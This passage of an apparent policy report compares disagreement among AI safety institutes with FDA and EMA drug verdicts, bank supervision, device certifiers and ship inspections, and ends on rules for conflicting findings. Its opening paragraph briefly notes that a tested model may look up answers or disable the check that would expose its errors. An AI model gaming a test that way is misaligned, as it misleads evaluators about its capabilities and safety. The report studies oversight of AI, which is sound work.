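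Successes need checking too. A model may find the answers online or in a file the testers left behind, or it may disable the check that would have shown its work to be wrong. Its training data may have included the test questions. An institute should therefore let others inspect the logs of a success before they treat it as proof. Even a genuine success with safeguards off does not show that ordinary customers could repeat it with safeguards on.

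Success is harder to judge when a test measures how much a model helps people. Other testers can check whether an attack on a computer works, but uplift has to be estimated by comparing two groups. If 8 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 5 of 20 complete it without, the model may have helped, or the first group may have contained a few more able people. A second study could find no difference even if neither institute made a mistake. An alarm about biological weapons may therefore be false, and a larger study is often the only way to find out.

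## Different verdicts on the same drug evidence in the US and the EU

Institutes that test an AI model separately may disagree because they ran different tests. Drug approvals show how much two expert regulators still disagree when they judge largely the same evidence. A drug company pays for clinical trials and sends the results to both the FDA in the United States and the EMA in the European Union. Each agency then decides for itself whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

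Two regulators can disagree about the facts, such as how many patients in a trial had a brain bleed. They can also agree on the facts but disagree about proof (how sure anyone should be that a drug works before patients can buy it) or values (how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit). More data can settle a dispute over facts, and often one over proof, because a strong enough result will satisfy even the stricter regulator. It will not settle a dispute over values, because two regulators could agree that a drug delays dementia by a few months and kills one patient in several hundred, and still differ on whether to allow it.

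In the example of the three institutes, repeating the test would be very useful if the institutes had measured different things, but almost useless if they disagreed about how much help to a would-be weapon maker is too much.

### How often the two agencies agree

Kashoki and colleagues, officials from the FDA and the EMA, compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs between 2014 and 2016. Paquet, in a legal commentary on their study, reports that the agencies agreed on 91 per cent of initial decisions, and on 98 per cent once companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, identifies the two drugs on which they still differed as corifollitropin alfa, a fertility treatment, and ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease. The EMA had approved both and the FDA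 neither, so the EMA is not always the stricter agency.

According to the EMA, the two agencies diverged most often because they disagreed about whether a drug worked, and next most often because companies had submitted different data to each. Companies often applied in the United States first, so the EMA sometimes saw longer follow-up or an extra trial. For most of the drugs it approved on the second attempt, the FDA relied on data that the EMA had received during its first review. Some of the early disagreement was therefore due only to timing.

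These rates are weaker evidence of shared judgment than they appear, because two agencies that approve most applications will often agree by chance. If each agency independently approved 90 per cent of applications at random, both would approve 81 per cent and both would reject 1 per cent, so they would agree 82 per cent of the time. Companies also tend to drop their weakest drugs before applying, which leaves fewer hard cases.

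Counting approvals also hides disagreements about who should get a drug. *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted* compared 36 new cancer drugs and found that the two agencies had approved notably different uses for 15 of them. Neither data maturity nor trial design explained the differences.

A later study of cancer drugs, *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It followed 36 uses of new cancer drugs that the FDA approved before any other agency between 2019 and 2023. The EMA had approved 28 of them by January 2025. For 19 of these, it relied on the same trials as the FDA but analysed them differently, for instance by counting a different group of patients or using results from a later date. The two agencies nearly always chose the same measure of success. The study does not separate the drugs the EMA refused from those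 never submitted to it.

When only one agency has approved a drug, the other has usually not refused it. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA did. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examined 814 American approvals for rare diseases and found that the EU had not authorised 271 of them by the end of 2023. The EMA had refused only nine. The paper concluded that in about three-quarters of the 271 cases the company had probably never applied, perhaps because European sales would not have justified the cost. An AI model's absence from a market would likewise be poor evidence that the evaluator there had objected to it.

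For generic drugs, where the main task is to check that a copy matches the original, the FDA found 95 per cent agreement with the EMA between 2017 and 2020. Serious disputes are uncommon and mostly involve drugs with weak or modest effects against diseases with few other treatments.

### Four disputed drugs

Three of the best-known recent disputes concern antibodies for early Alzheimer's disease. Patients receive them by infusion, and they clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain. All three can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which show up on scans. Most patients notice nothing, but a few become seriously ill or die. The risk is highest for people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene. The fourth drug, AMX0035, was for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement.

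| Drug | United States | European Union | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | Accelerated approval in June 2021 | EMA refusal in December 2021; application withdrawn in April 2022 | Proof |
| Lecanemab | Accelerated approval in January 2023, full approval in July 2023 | EMA refusal in July 2024, reversed in November; authorised for a narrower group in April 2025 | Values |
| Donanemab | Full approval in July 2024 | EMA refusal in March 2025, reversed in July; authorised for a narrower group in September 2025 | Proof and values |
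| AMX0035 | Full approval in September 2022; withdrawn by the company in 2024 | EMA refusal in June 2023, confirmed in October | Proof |

### Aducanumab

The American company Biogen tested aducanumab in two trials with more than 3,000 patients in total. In one, patients on the high dose declined about 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other found no benefit. BioWorld's *CHMP rejects Biogen's application for European approval of Aduhelm in Alzheimer's* reports that the FDA's outside advisers voted eight to one against the drug in November 2020, with two abstentions, and that three of them resigned when the agency approved it anyway.

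The FDA used its accelerated procedure, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The effect here was the reduction in amyloid. According to BioPharma-Reporter's *Biogen receives ‘negative trend vote’ for aducanumab in the EU* (2021), the FDA also required a new trial to verify that patients did better.

The EMA agreed with the FDA that aducanumab cleared amyloid. But in its *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021), the EMA objected that nobody had established a link between clearing amyloid and clinical improvement, and that the results of the two trials conflicted. It also doubted that doctors could properly monitor the swelling and bleeding. The agencies differed on whether clearing amyloid was enough to put the drug on sale while researchers looked for a clinical benefit.

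Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew the application in April 2022, after the EMA's medicines committee indicated that the data would not support approval, according to Alzheimer's Disease International's *EMA refuses marketing authorisation application for Aduhelm*. In January 2024 the company gave up the drug, citing its commercial priorities, and ended early the FDA-required trial that might have settled the argument.

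### Lecanemab

Lecanemab had better evidence. In its main trial, 1,795 patients took the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Doctors rated each patient's symptoms from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning worse impairment. Scores rose by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on the placebo, a difference of 0.45.

The FDA gave lecanemab full approval based on this trial. It put a prominent warning on the label and advised doctors to test for ApoE4, but it let patients with two copies take the drug if they and their doctors accepted the risk. Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Israel had also approved the drug by the time the EMA ruled, according to Citeline's *EU Blow For Alzheimer’s Drug Leqembi; Eisai To Appeal*.

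In July 2024 the EMA refused the drug for all patients. It considered the effect too small to justify the risk of serious side effects, which is a value judgement rather than a finding that the drug had no effect.

The manufacturer, Eisai, asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding patients with two copies of the gene. It reanalysed the existing trial without the 274 patients in that group, so it did not need a new one (EMA, 2024). Among the remaining patients, the difference in scores was 0.53 points. Of those who took the drug, 8.9 per cent had swelling and 12.9 per cent had small bleeds, compared with 12.6 and 16.9 per cent of all treated patients. In November the EMA recommended approval for this narrower group, with regular brain scans, a registry of patients and controls on who could prescribe the drug.

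The re-examination brought the two agencies closer, but they still disagreed. Both knew that people with two copies of the gene faced more danger, but only the FDA let those patients choose whether to take lecanemab. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* argues that whether to accept such uncertainty is a matter of preference, not a scientific problem. It describes the FDA as more liberal and the EMA as more paternalistic, which fits lecanemab well but not ataluren.

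### Donanemab

The EMA's two opinions on donanemab are harder to reconcile. The trial enrolled 1,736 patients and measured memory and daily functioning on a scale from 0 to 144. Scores fell by about 11 points on the drug and 13 on the placebo (EMA, 2025). Scans found swelling or bleeding in 36.8 per cent of treated patients and 14.9 per cent of those on the placebo, according to Alzheimer Europe (2025), a federation of patient groups.

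In March 2025 the EMA refused the drug even for people with no copy of ApoE4, who face the least risk. Four months later it recommended approval for a larger group, those with one copy or none. According to the EMA's *Assessment report Kisunla* (2025), the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, had since supplied three years of follow-up data and proposed a gentler starting dose, which in a separate trial cut the rate of swelling in this group from 20.4 to 14.7 per cent. The EMA also required more scans and barred the drug for patients on blood thinners.

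Eli Lilly also reanalysed the main trial for the re-examination. Patients who drop out leave no final score, so statisticians have to assume one. A strict method assumes that someone who stopped taking the drug ended up no better than the placebo group. A milder one assumes that the patient kept the benefit gained before leaving. The company applied the strict assumption to patients who died or left because of serious swelling or bleeding, and the milder one to the rest. This gave a benefit of 2.65 points for the narrower group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.04 to 4.26. An expert panel had earlier considered an estimate of 1.58 points for the whole trial. The two figures cover different patients, so the choice of method explains at most part of the gap. But the estimated size of the effect still depended partly on an assumption that no one could check.

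The panel had agreed unanimously that the benefit was too small to matter to patients. Published research put the smallest meaningful change for an individual at 5 points for mild impairment and 9 for mild dementia. The committee's majority replied that the effect was "modest but robust" and that patients on the drug had a 38 per cent lower risk of moving to a worse stage of the disease.

Sixteen committee members signed a dissent, including Daniela Philadelphy, who had led the re-examination, and Peter Mol, who had led the original assessment. They thought a drug supported by a single main trial needed more compelling results, and noted that the true slowing could be under 10 per cent. They also made the value judgement that such a small benefit could not justify potentially fatal side effects. Across the whole clinical programme, seven patients in the narrower group had died from swelling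 or bleeding, and six of them carried one copy of the gene.

These people belonged to the same agency, applied the same law and had the same file. A joint panel of AI institutes should therefore expect some split votes, even if its members share every log and test result.

### AMX0035

The evidence for AMX0035 was thinner than for any of the Alzheimer's drugs. In a 24-week trial of 137 patients, those on the drug lost physical function somewhat more slowly than those on a placebo. The FDA's advisers voted six to four against it in March 2022. The company, Amylyx, then supplied more analyses and promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed. In September the advisers voted seven to two in favour, and the FDA approved the drug that month. Citeline's *Bad News For Amylyx As EMA Upholds Rejection Of ALS Drug Albrioza* reports that Canada had already approved it in June, on condition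 of further evidence.

A company statement carried by Medthority confirms that Amylyx relied on the same trial in Europe, but EMA reached the opposite decision. EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Albrioza (sodium phenylbutyrate / ursodoxicoltaurine)* (2023) explains that the agency did not find the slower decline convincing and considered the survival data unreliable because of how the company had collected and analysed them. Safety was not the main concern, so the dispute was almost entirely about the strength of the evidence.

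In March 2024 Amylyx announced that the larger trial, with 664 patients, had found no benefit. The next month Amylyx began withdrawing the drug in the United States and Canada, as it had promised.

The EMA was right to doubt that AMX0035 worked, but one result does not show that its standard of proof is better. If the drug had worked, Europeans with a fatal disease would have waited well over a year longer than Americans for it, and many would have died in that time. The American mistake mainly wasted money and gave patients false hope, because the side effects were fairly mild. How much proof to demand depends on which of these mistakes seems worse, so disputes over proof often stem from disputes over values.

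### What regular contact achieved

The two agencies began building closer ties in 2003, long before any of these decisions. They run joint working groups on subjects such as cancer, rare diseases and statistics, and can advise a company in parallel while it plans its trials. The groups share information but do not make joint decisions. The EMA credits this contact with much of the agencies' agreement, which is plausible but hard to prove because nobody knows how often they would have agreed without it.

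Contact seems to help regulators notice the same problems. Kashoki and colleagues found "remarkable similarity" in the scientific issues the agencies raised about the same applications. But regulators can agree that a trial is small, or that a side effect is worrying, and still disagree about whether to approve the drug. In 2019 the EMA's committee judged that the main trial of glutamine for sickle cell disease had not shown that the drug reduced painful crises or hospital visits. The FDA had approved it on evidence of fewer hospital visits for those crises.

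American and European regulators do not always receive the same data on a drug. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, describes research in which 13 of 19 trials had different efficacy figures in the American and European submissions. In six of them the difference was more than 10 per cent. Differences in timing and legal requirements may explain some of this. The finding is still a useful warning for AI institutes that plan to rely on a developer's documents, because the developer may not have sent every institute the same ones.

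### Why both verdicts can stand

The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. The EMA makes a recommendation, and the European Commission then makes a decision that binds the EU. The US and the EU accept each other's inspections of most drug factories, but each makes this final judgement without needing the other's agreement. A country that relies on foreign assessments, as Britain does for some medicines, has to choose which to follow when they conflict.

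Amylyx could sell its drug to Americans and not to Europeans, and nobody had to decide which regulator was right. Medicines of this kind mostly stay within the markets that approve them, because patients need a prescription and, for the Alzheimer's drugs, also a clinic and repeated brain scans. Alzheimer Europe (2024) pointed out that wealthier patients might travel abroad for lecanemab, which it called unfair to everyone else. The group found the EMA's refusal hard to understand but supported independent assessment in each region.

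A patient who does travel has usually been told about the side effects, and they do not spread to neighbours who stayed at home. Two societies can therefore reasonably weigh the same harm differently, since each regulator answers to the people who will live with its decision.

The EMA also learned from the earlier American approval of donanemab. When it re-examined the drug, it had up to nine months of safety reports on patients taking it in ordinary use in the United States and Japan.

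### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI institutes rarely start from the same evidence. Each chooses its own test tasks and settings, so they can disagree about the facts before they consider standards of proof or value judgments. They also publish less of their reasoning than the EMA, whose 246-page report on donanemab includes the dissenting view.

Limiting a drug's approval to fewer patients is partly like limiting access to an AI model, as Anthropic did when it supplied Mythos only to selected partners. The excluded patients are the ones the drug would put at risk, and they have little reason to evade the restriction. With a model that has dangerous biological capabilities, the developer most needs to exclude people who want to misuse it, and they will look for ways around the controls.

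Letting one market go first is also much riskier with AI than with medicines. It works for medicines because a bad drug usually causes injuries that doctors can count, and the regulator or the company can then withdraw it. Countries might also be able to learn from each other's experience of AI harms that are frequent and limited, such as poor medical advice. But if a model could help cause a pandemic, there might be no clear evidence of the danger until one had begun.

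Such a pandemic would spread beyond the market that cleared the model. Medicines have effects across borders only in exceptional cases, such as when heavy use of antibiotics in one country breeds resistant bacteria that travel to others, but with a dangerous model those effects would be the main concern. The argument that each society may set its own balance of harm and benefit is much weaker when one society's choice exposes the others to harm.

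The US and the EU cannot each apply their own verdict on whether to halt a training run, because the run produces a single set of weights. The FDA can stop a drug trial in American hospitals while European regulators let it continue in theirs, since each hospital treats its own patients. If the American institute considers a training run safe and a European one does not, the developer either continues or stops, and one of the two verdicts has no effect.

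## Do developers seek out the most lenient evaluator?

If competent evaluators can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, a developer has good reason to care which one evaluates its model. In the example of the three institutes, a developer that expected an unfavorable verdict from the third could withhold the model from it. That would be forum shopping, which means choosing a jurisdiction or evaluator because it is more likely to give the verdict the developer wants.

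Forum shopping is hard to prove because it is defined partly by motive. A developer may prefer an institute because it has better biologists, works faster or already knows the company's systems. A useful check is whether the developer would have made the same choice if every evaluator were equally strict.

Banks, device manufacturers and shipowners have all sought out lenient oversight or had ample opportunity to. AI developers have so far shown little sign of doing so, but this is only mildly reassuring. Few AI evaluators can stop a release, so developers have little reason to avoid the strict ones.

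### What a developer could move

| What moves | Cost to the developer | What the developer might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Very high | Some of the home country's authority, but not the rules of foreign markets |
| Training site | High | The authority of the country that housed the old data centre |
| Place of first release | Low | A strict market's rules, until the model goes on sale there |
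| Choice of evaluator | Almost nothing where testing is voluntary | An unwelcome finding before release |

Moving the headquarters would be hardest. Many of the leading American companies' researchers live around San Francisco, and some would change jobs rather than move abroad. The company would also have to move its model weights abroad, which the Commerce Department could probably treat as an export of technology. It would still be subject to the rules of the foreign countries where it does business.

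Developers can move training abroad without relocating the company, and they already rent data centres in other countries. But a frontier training run needs huge amounts of electricity and advanced chips. American companies design most of the best chips, so the US government can use export licences to decide which countries get them in bulk. A lenient government has little to offer developers if it can't get those chips.

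The two easy ways for a developer to avoid an evaluator are to block users by location and to decline to work with an institute. Neither lets it escape its home government's authority. Forum shopping is therefore a much bigger threat to host markets than to home governments. It most threatens institutes such as UK AISI that test with the developer's consent.

### When a lenient certifier is worth choosing

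The usual fear is a race to the bottom, in which companies go wherever the rules are loosest and other governments relax theirs to win them back. Evaluators may also become more lenient to attract developers. Reilly and Klerman (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that some American judges want more cases, for prestige or to help the local economy, and tilt the law towards plaintiffs because plaintiffs choose the court. An AI institute earns no fees from developers, but it needs their models to do its work, so it has a similar reason to be lenient.

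However, firms do not always want the most lenient certifier. In Lerner and Tirole's (2006) *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, a product's owner picks a certifier, knowing that some sympathize with owners more than others do. The certifier studies the product, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt the product. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse it, but users give that certifier's approval more weight. Gill and Sgroi's *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer* describes the same trade-off for products that face a public test before launch.

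A small example shows how this works. Suppose that a share *q* of products is safe, and that a certifier passes every safe product and a share *λ* of the unsafe ones. A user who knows both numbers should believe that a product with a certificate is safe with probability

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*λ*).

If *q* is 0.6, a strict certifier that passes a tenth of unsafe products leaves users 94 per cent confident, while a lenient one that passes half of them leaves users 75 per cent confident. If users insist on 80 per cent, the lenient certificate won't satisfy them, and the firm has to risk failing the strict test. But if *q* is 0.75, perhaps because the firm has a good reputation, the lenient certificate raises users' confidence to 86 per cent, so the firm can use the lenient certifier.

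Lerner and Tirole similarly conclude that owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. By that logic, the AI developers with the best reputations would have the most freedom to pick a lenient evaluator.

In this model, users' scepticism restrains firms, but it may not restrain AI developers much. A company buying a coding assistant cares whether it writes good code. The company loses nothing directly if the assistant also helps a stranger make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay more for one that passed a strict biology test. The people at risk are mostly not customers. Governments would have to be the sceptics instead, for instance by refusing to rely on clearances from institutes they consider lenient.

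Secrecy makes it easier to shop for a lenient evaluator. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies sellers who apply to a demanding certifier first and move down to an easier one if rejected. These sellers want rejections kept quiet, and many certifiers do so. For example, a company that disliked a proposed credit rating could pay the rating agency a "break-up fee", and the rating might never be published. AI testing agreements with unpublished terms could similarly let developers keep unfavorable results quiet.

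Farhi and colleagues found that compulsory disclosure of rejections, the obvious remedy, has mixed effects on buyers, who can end up knowing less about quality. One likely reason is that a seller who fears a public rejection may skip the demanding certifier and go straight to the easy one. Disclosure therefore works best when the seller cannot avoid the strict test. Their model assumes that certifiers of the same kind always reach the same result, so it does not cover sellers who keep applying in the hope of a lucky pass.

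### When strict markets raise standards

Strict rules can also spread. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, called this the "California effect" after the state's car emission standards. California was too large a market for carmakers to abandon, and once they had built cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. Other US states later adopted California's standards.

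According to Anu Bradford, the Brussels effect occurs only when the target of regulation cannot move. A company can move its capital out of Europe but not its European consumers, so a rule about what it may sell to them is hard to escape without giving up the sales. A rule about where or how it trains a model is easier to avoid. A race to the bottom is therefore less likely over the sale of AI models than over their training and internal use, where host markets already have the least power.

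### BCCI and the split supervision of banks

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) is the standard cautionary example of a company dividing itself between supervisors. Founded in 1972, it had its holding company and one main bank in Luxembourg, a second main bank in the Cayman Islands, and its working headquarters in London. It operated in about 70 countries, and until 1987 it used different auditors for the two main banks.

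No supervisor was responsible for the whole BCCI group. One of its banks was formally based in Luxembourg but did almost all of its business elsewhere, and Luxembourg's law did not allow officials to supervise the holding company as a bank. The Bank of England could see the London offices but treated Luxembourg as the lead supervisor. BCCI could hide losses and sham loans by moving them between its parts. In the United States, the Federal Reserve spent 1989 and 1990 investigating whether BCCI secretly controlled a large American banking group. BCCI's representatives denied it, and the records available to American officials did not disprove the denial.

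Supervisors from several countries began meeting in the late 1980s to share information. They closed most of the bank BCCI on 5 July 1991, after its auditors reported fraud on a huge scale. BCCI owed its creditors more than £10 billion, according to Leighton's *Rounding up the black sheep*.

The Basel Committee, in which the main banking supervisors set common standards, responded in 1992 with four minimum standards. A capable home supervisor must oversee all of an international bank's business worldwide. The home and host supervisors must both agree before the bank opens a foreign office. The home supervisor must be able to get information from the bank's foreign offices. A host supervisor that decides a bank does not meet these standards can restrict the bank's operations or keep it out.

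The fourth standard did the most to discourage banks from seeking lenient supervisors, because a bank that chose a weak home supervisor could now lose access to other markets. A 1991 US law had already tied a foreign bank's entry to the quality of its home supervision. A 1995 EU directive required banks to have their head office in the country where they were registered, and its preamble stated that supervisors should refuse a bank that had clearly chosen one member state to evade another's stricter rules.

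*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that these reforms did not significantly improve international regulation and left gaps that banks could use. A later report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) discussed the trouble home supervisors had, or expected to have, getting information from other countries. A bank can also have a weak home supervisor without having sought one out. In 2008 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed after taking deposits from hundreds of thousands of British and Dutch savers through branches that Iceland supervised.

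An AI developer could end up as divided between countries as BCCI was, even without intending to. It might have its headquarters in one country, train its models in another and release them first in a third. An institute that tests only the finished product would see only part of the company, as the Bank of England saw only part of BCCI.

### Europe's device certifiers and the fake hip

Medical devices are a closer parallel because the manufacturer chooses who tests its product. In the EU, private or semi-public certifiers called notified bodies assess all but the least risky devices. The manufacturer pays the body it chooses, and a certificate from any of them allows the device to be sold throughout the European market.

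In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* investigated how strict these certifiers were. Undercover reporters posed as a Chinese manufacturer with a new metal hip, modelled on one that its maker had recalled for safety reasons. Their dossier stated that the hip produced potentially toxic levels of metal ions. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a press release from the *BMJ*, says they approached 14 certifiers in five countries.

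The certifiers competed on price, speed and promised success rates. They quoted prices from €2,750 to €50,000. An official at a Czech certifier said it was on the manufacturers' side, "not on the side of patients", and a Hungarian certifier said its clients rarely if ever failed. Only a few certifiers would have insisted on a clinical study. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that the hip received provisional approval in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and that one certifier's fee depended on whether the product passed.

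Certifiers also sought customers outside Europe. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting in Seoul where the Czech certifier's Korean partner all but guaranteed that the hip would reach the European market. One employee said, "We only focus on how to help our clients."

The certifiers disputed the investigation's account. The Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reports that a government inquiry concluded that the country's certifiers had understood the risks and had issued no certificate, contract or offer. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that a spokesman for another certifier, SGS, said its technical review would have caught the problem. No certifier appears to have issued a final certificate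 for the hip. The investigation is therefore good evidence that certifiers advertised leniency, but weaker evidence of how often they certified dangerous devices.

The reporters approached several certifiers even though European law already required a manufacturer to declare that it had not applied to another certifier for the same assessment. Certifiers had no shared record of applications, so they could do little to check the declaration.

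### The PIP scandal and the tightening that followed

European governments were already dealing with a worse case, that of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had for years filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants before France recalled them in March 2010. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) reports that the certifier always announced its visits in advance and that nobody tested the implants in a laboratory. PIP committed fraud, and there is no sign that it had searched for a lenient certifier, but a certifier that depends on its clients for income has little reason to inspect them unannounced.

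In February 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed to tighten controls. Multinational teams of auditors began inspecting the certifiers, at first with their consent. By May 2014 they had covered 22 of the 23 countries that had certifiers. Every inspection found between 5 and 20 faults, and in about half of the countries the certifier had at least one major fault. Some certifiers had to suspend or limit their work, and one lost its authorization. Several others closed without waiting for an inspection. The most common problems included poor evidence that staff were qualified and shallow reviews of manufacturers' clinical data.

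Joint inspections became compulsory in late 2013. The European Commission's *PIP Action Plan* credits them with making countries interpret the requirements for certifiers in the same way. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, reproduced on EUR-Lex, went further:

- A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment.
- It must tell a new certifier about any earlier refusal, and about any application that it withdrew before a decision.
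- A certifier must inform all the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application.
- Certifiers must publish their standard fees.
- If a certifier falls short and its own government does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw its authorization.

The number of certifiers fell. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* links the scrutiny after the fake hip to a drop from 75 to 58 under the old rules, and only 11 had qualified under the new ones by February 2020. *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* counts 37 in January 2023 and reports much higher costs for manufacturers. A Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU counts 51 and acknowledges that the shortage created bottlenecks and a risk that critical devices would disappear from the market. The EU had to give manufacturers more time. Having fewer and stricter certifiers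 makes it harder to shop for a lenient one, but patients may wait longer for useful devices.

### Flags of convenience and port inspections

Shipping had the same problem on a larger scale. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for the ship's safety. Some countries, such as Liberia and Panama, register foreign owners' ships for a fee. An owner who dislikes one country's inspectors can re-register in another at little cost.

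In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. France, which had no say in the ship's certification, bore most of the damage. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. An inspector can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, whatever certificates it carries.

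The authorities also share their results and rank flags on white, grey and black lists by how often inspectors detain each flag's ships. Inspectors check ships with poor records or poorly ranked flags more often, and a ship they detain repeatedly can lose access to ports across the region. Port inspectors thus made lenient flags less attractive to shipowners, much as customers in Lerner and Tirole's model make a lenient certificate less valuable by trusting it less.

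Inspectors detained ships in almost one in ten inspections in 2000 but only about one in thirty by 2010. Other changes, including the scrapping of old tankers, contributed to the fall. Still, Liberia is now on the white list, so a registry can attract foreign owners without being lax.

Port inspectors have two advantages over AI institutes. They apply international conventions that most countries have accepted, so a flag state and a port state at least agree on what a safe ship is. Ships also have to enter a port to trade there, which puts them within the inspectors' reach. Ships can escape inspection by staying away, and many of the tankers that have carried Russian oil since 2022 avoid European ports, with some sailing under false flags. In much the same way, host-market institutes can't reach an AI model that its developer uses only internally.

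### What AI developers have done so far

Companies have often launched AI products late in Europe or not at all. Google's chatbot Bard arrived in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its first release, because the Irish data protection regulator had questions. In 2024 Meta kept the image-reading versions of its Llama models out of the EU and complained of unpredictable regulation. ABC News reported that Apple and the EU blamed each other in June 2026 for a delay to Apple's new assistant. A study described in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also cites privacy law as a cause of delays.

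These delays are poor evidence of forum shopping over dangerous capabilities. The known disputes were mostly about privacy and competition, and most of the examples predate the AI Office's power to test models. No known delay followed a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Staying out of a market also means giving up sales that a company would keep if it switched from a strict certifier to a lenient one.

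Companies' responses to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models are another kind of evidence. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

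Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice but still has the same evaluator, because the AI Act and the AI Office apply to it anyway. It chose to prove compliance another way, which may be harder. xAI signed only the chapter on dangerous capabilities, the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to avoid safety checks. Signing is easy, though, and is weak evidence of how a company would behave if a test went badly.

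The releases that reached only one country and Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI don't show that developers chose the more lenient evaluator, though they look more suspicious at first. The White House had asked developers for both kinds of limit.

Whether a developer is obeying an American request for delay or evading a test, the host country's institute does not see the model before release. Rules aimed at companies could deter evasion, but only an agreement with Washington could stop the American government from asking for a delay. A company may also welcome a request that spares it an unwelcome test. The administration reversed its position in October, so a developer can no longer cite such a request as its reason for keeping a new model from UK AISI.

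Some evidence suggests that developers do not seek out the most lenient evaluator. They kept giving UK AISI their models after it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in earlier ones. Anthropic invited METR back after METR had judged that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold. One possible explanation, from Lerner and Tirole's model, is that a good opinion is more valuable when it comes from a tough reviewer.

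A simpler explanation is that a bad finding from these evaluators does the developer little harm, because they cannot block a release. The same developers might choose differently if an institute's finding automatically delayed a launch by three months. The AI Office is the first evaluator that can impose such serious consequences on most of the leading developers, and four months of cautious enforcement is too short a time to tell whether they will try to avoid the office.

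### Which remedies could work for AI

The host country's right to repeat an inspection has the best record. It made registering ships under a lax flag a poor choice for shipowners, and the Basel standards gave host banking supervisors a similar power to refuse banks that were badly supervised at home. The EU has the right to re-inspect AI models on its market, but Britain does not. The right is of little use unless it includes access to a version of the model with its safeguards off, because otherwise the second institute would be running an easier test than the first.

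Shared records helped in shipping because owners could not avoid generating them. Any ship that entered a European port might be inspected, and other ports would see the result. The shared record for medical devices is newer. Use of the EU's database of certificates became compulsory on 28 May 2026, according to *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026) by the Irish regulator HPRA. The British certifier BSI explains that certifiers must also enter refused and withdrawn applications. It is too early to know whether this has reduced shopping for lenient certifiers.

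AI institutes could keep a similar log without new laws. For each model, it would list which institutes had asked for access, which had received it and when, which version they tested, and whether the developer had ended a test early. It need not reveal any dangerous results. Other governments would then know when only evaluators picked by the developer had cleared a model, though a blank entry would not prove bad faith. The log should also record requests from governments, so that nobody mistakes a developer's compliance with them for an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Developers would have to agree to the log in their testing agreements, but a refusal would at least draw attention.

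A ban on second applications needs more care. Even the EU's medical device rules let a manufacturer try another certifier after a refusal, though it must disclose the refusal and cannot apply to two certifiers at once. European drug law is stricter in one respect, because if one member state is already examining a medicine, other national regulators must decline to assess it and the company has to use a joint procedure instead.

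An outright ban would be a mistake for AI, since a developer that fails a test should fix the model and have it tested again. A better rule would require the developer to return the fixed model to the institute that found the problem. Other institutes could test it only if they had the first institute's finding, so the developer could not look for one that didn't know about the problem. If the developer believed the first institute had made a mistake, it could ask a second one to examine the same logs.

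## Rules for deciding when national findings conflict

Even if a developer gives its model to every institute and hides nothing, someone still has to turn several findings into one ruling. In the example of the three institutes, two cleared the model and one raised an alarm. There are at least six possible rules for such a case:

- Any single alarm halts the release.
- A majority of alarms, here two of the three, halts it.
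- Only a unanimous alarm halts it.
- One designated institute decides, and the others advise.
- The finding with the best evidence prevails, even if it is outnumbered.
- An alarm halts the release provisionally, until the institutes have retested the model together.

The model would go on sale under a majority rule, a unanimity rule, or a rule giving the home institute the final say. A rule that makes halting easier stops more of the dangerous models but also more of the safe ones, so the choice depends on how often institutes make each kind of mistake and how much harm each does.

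### The error rates of the simple rules

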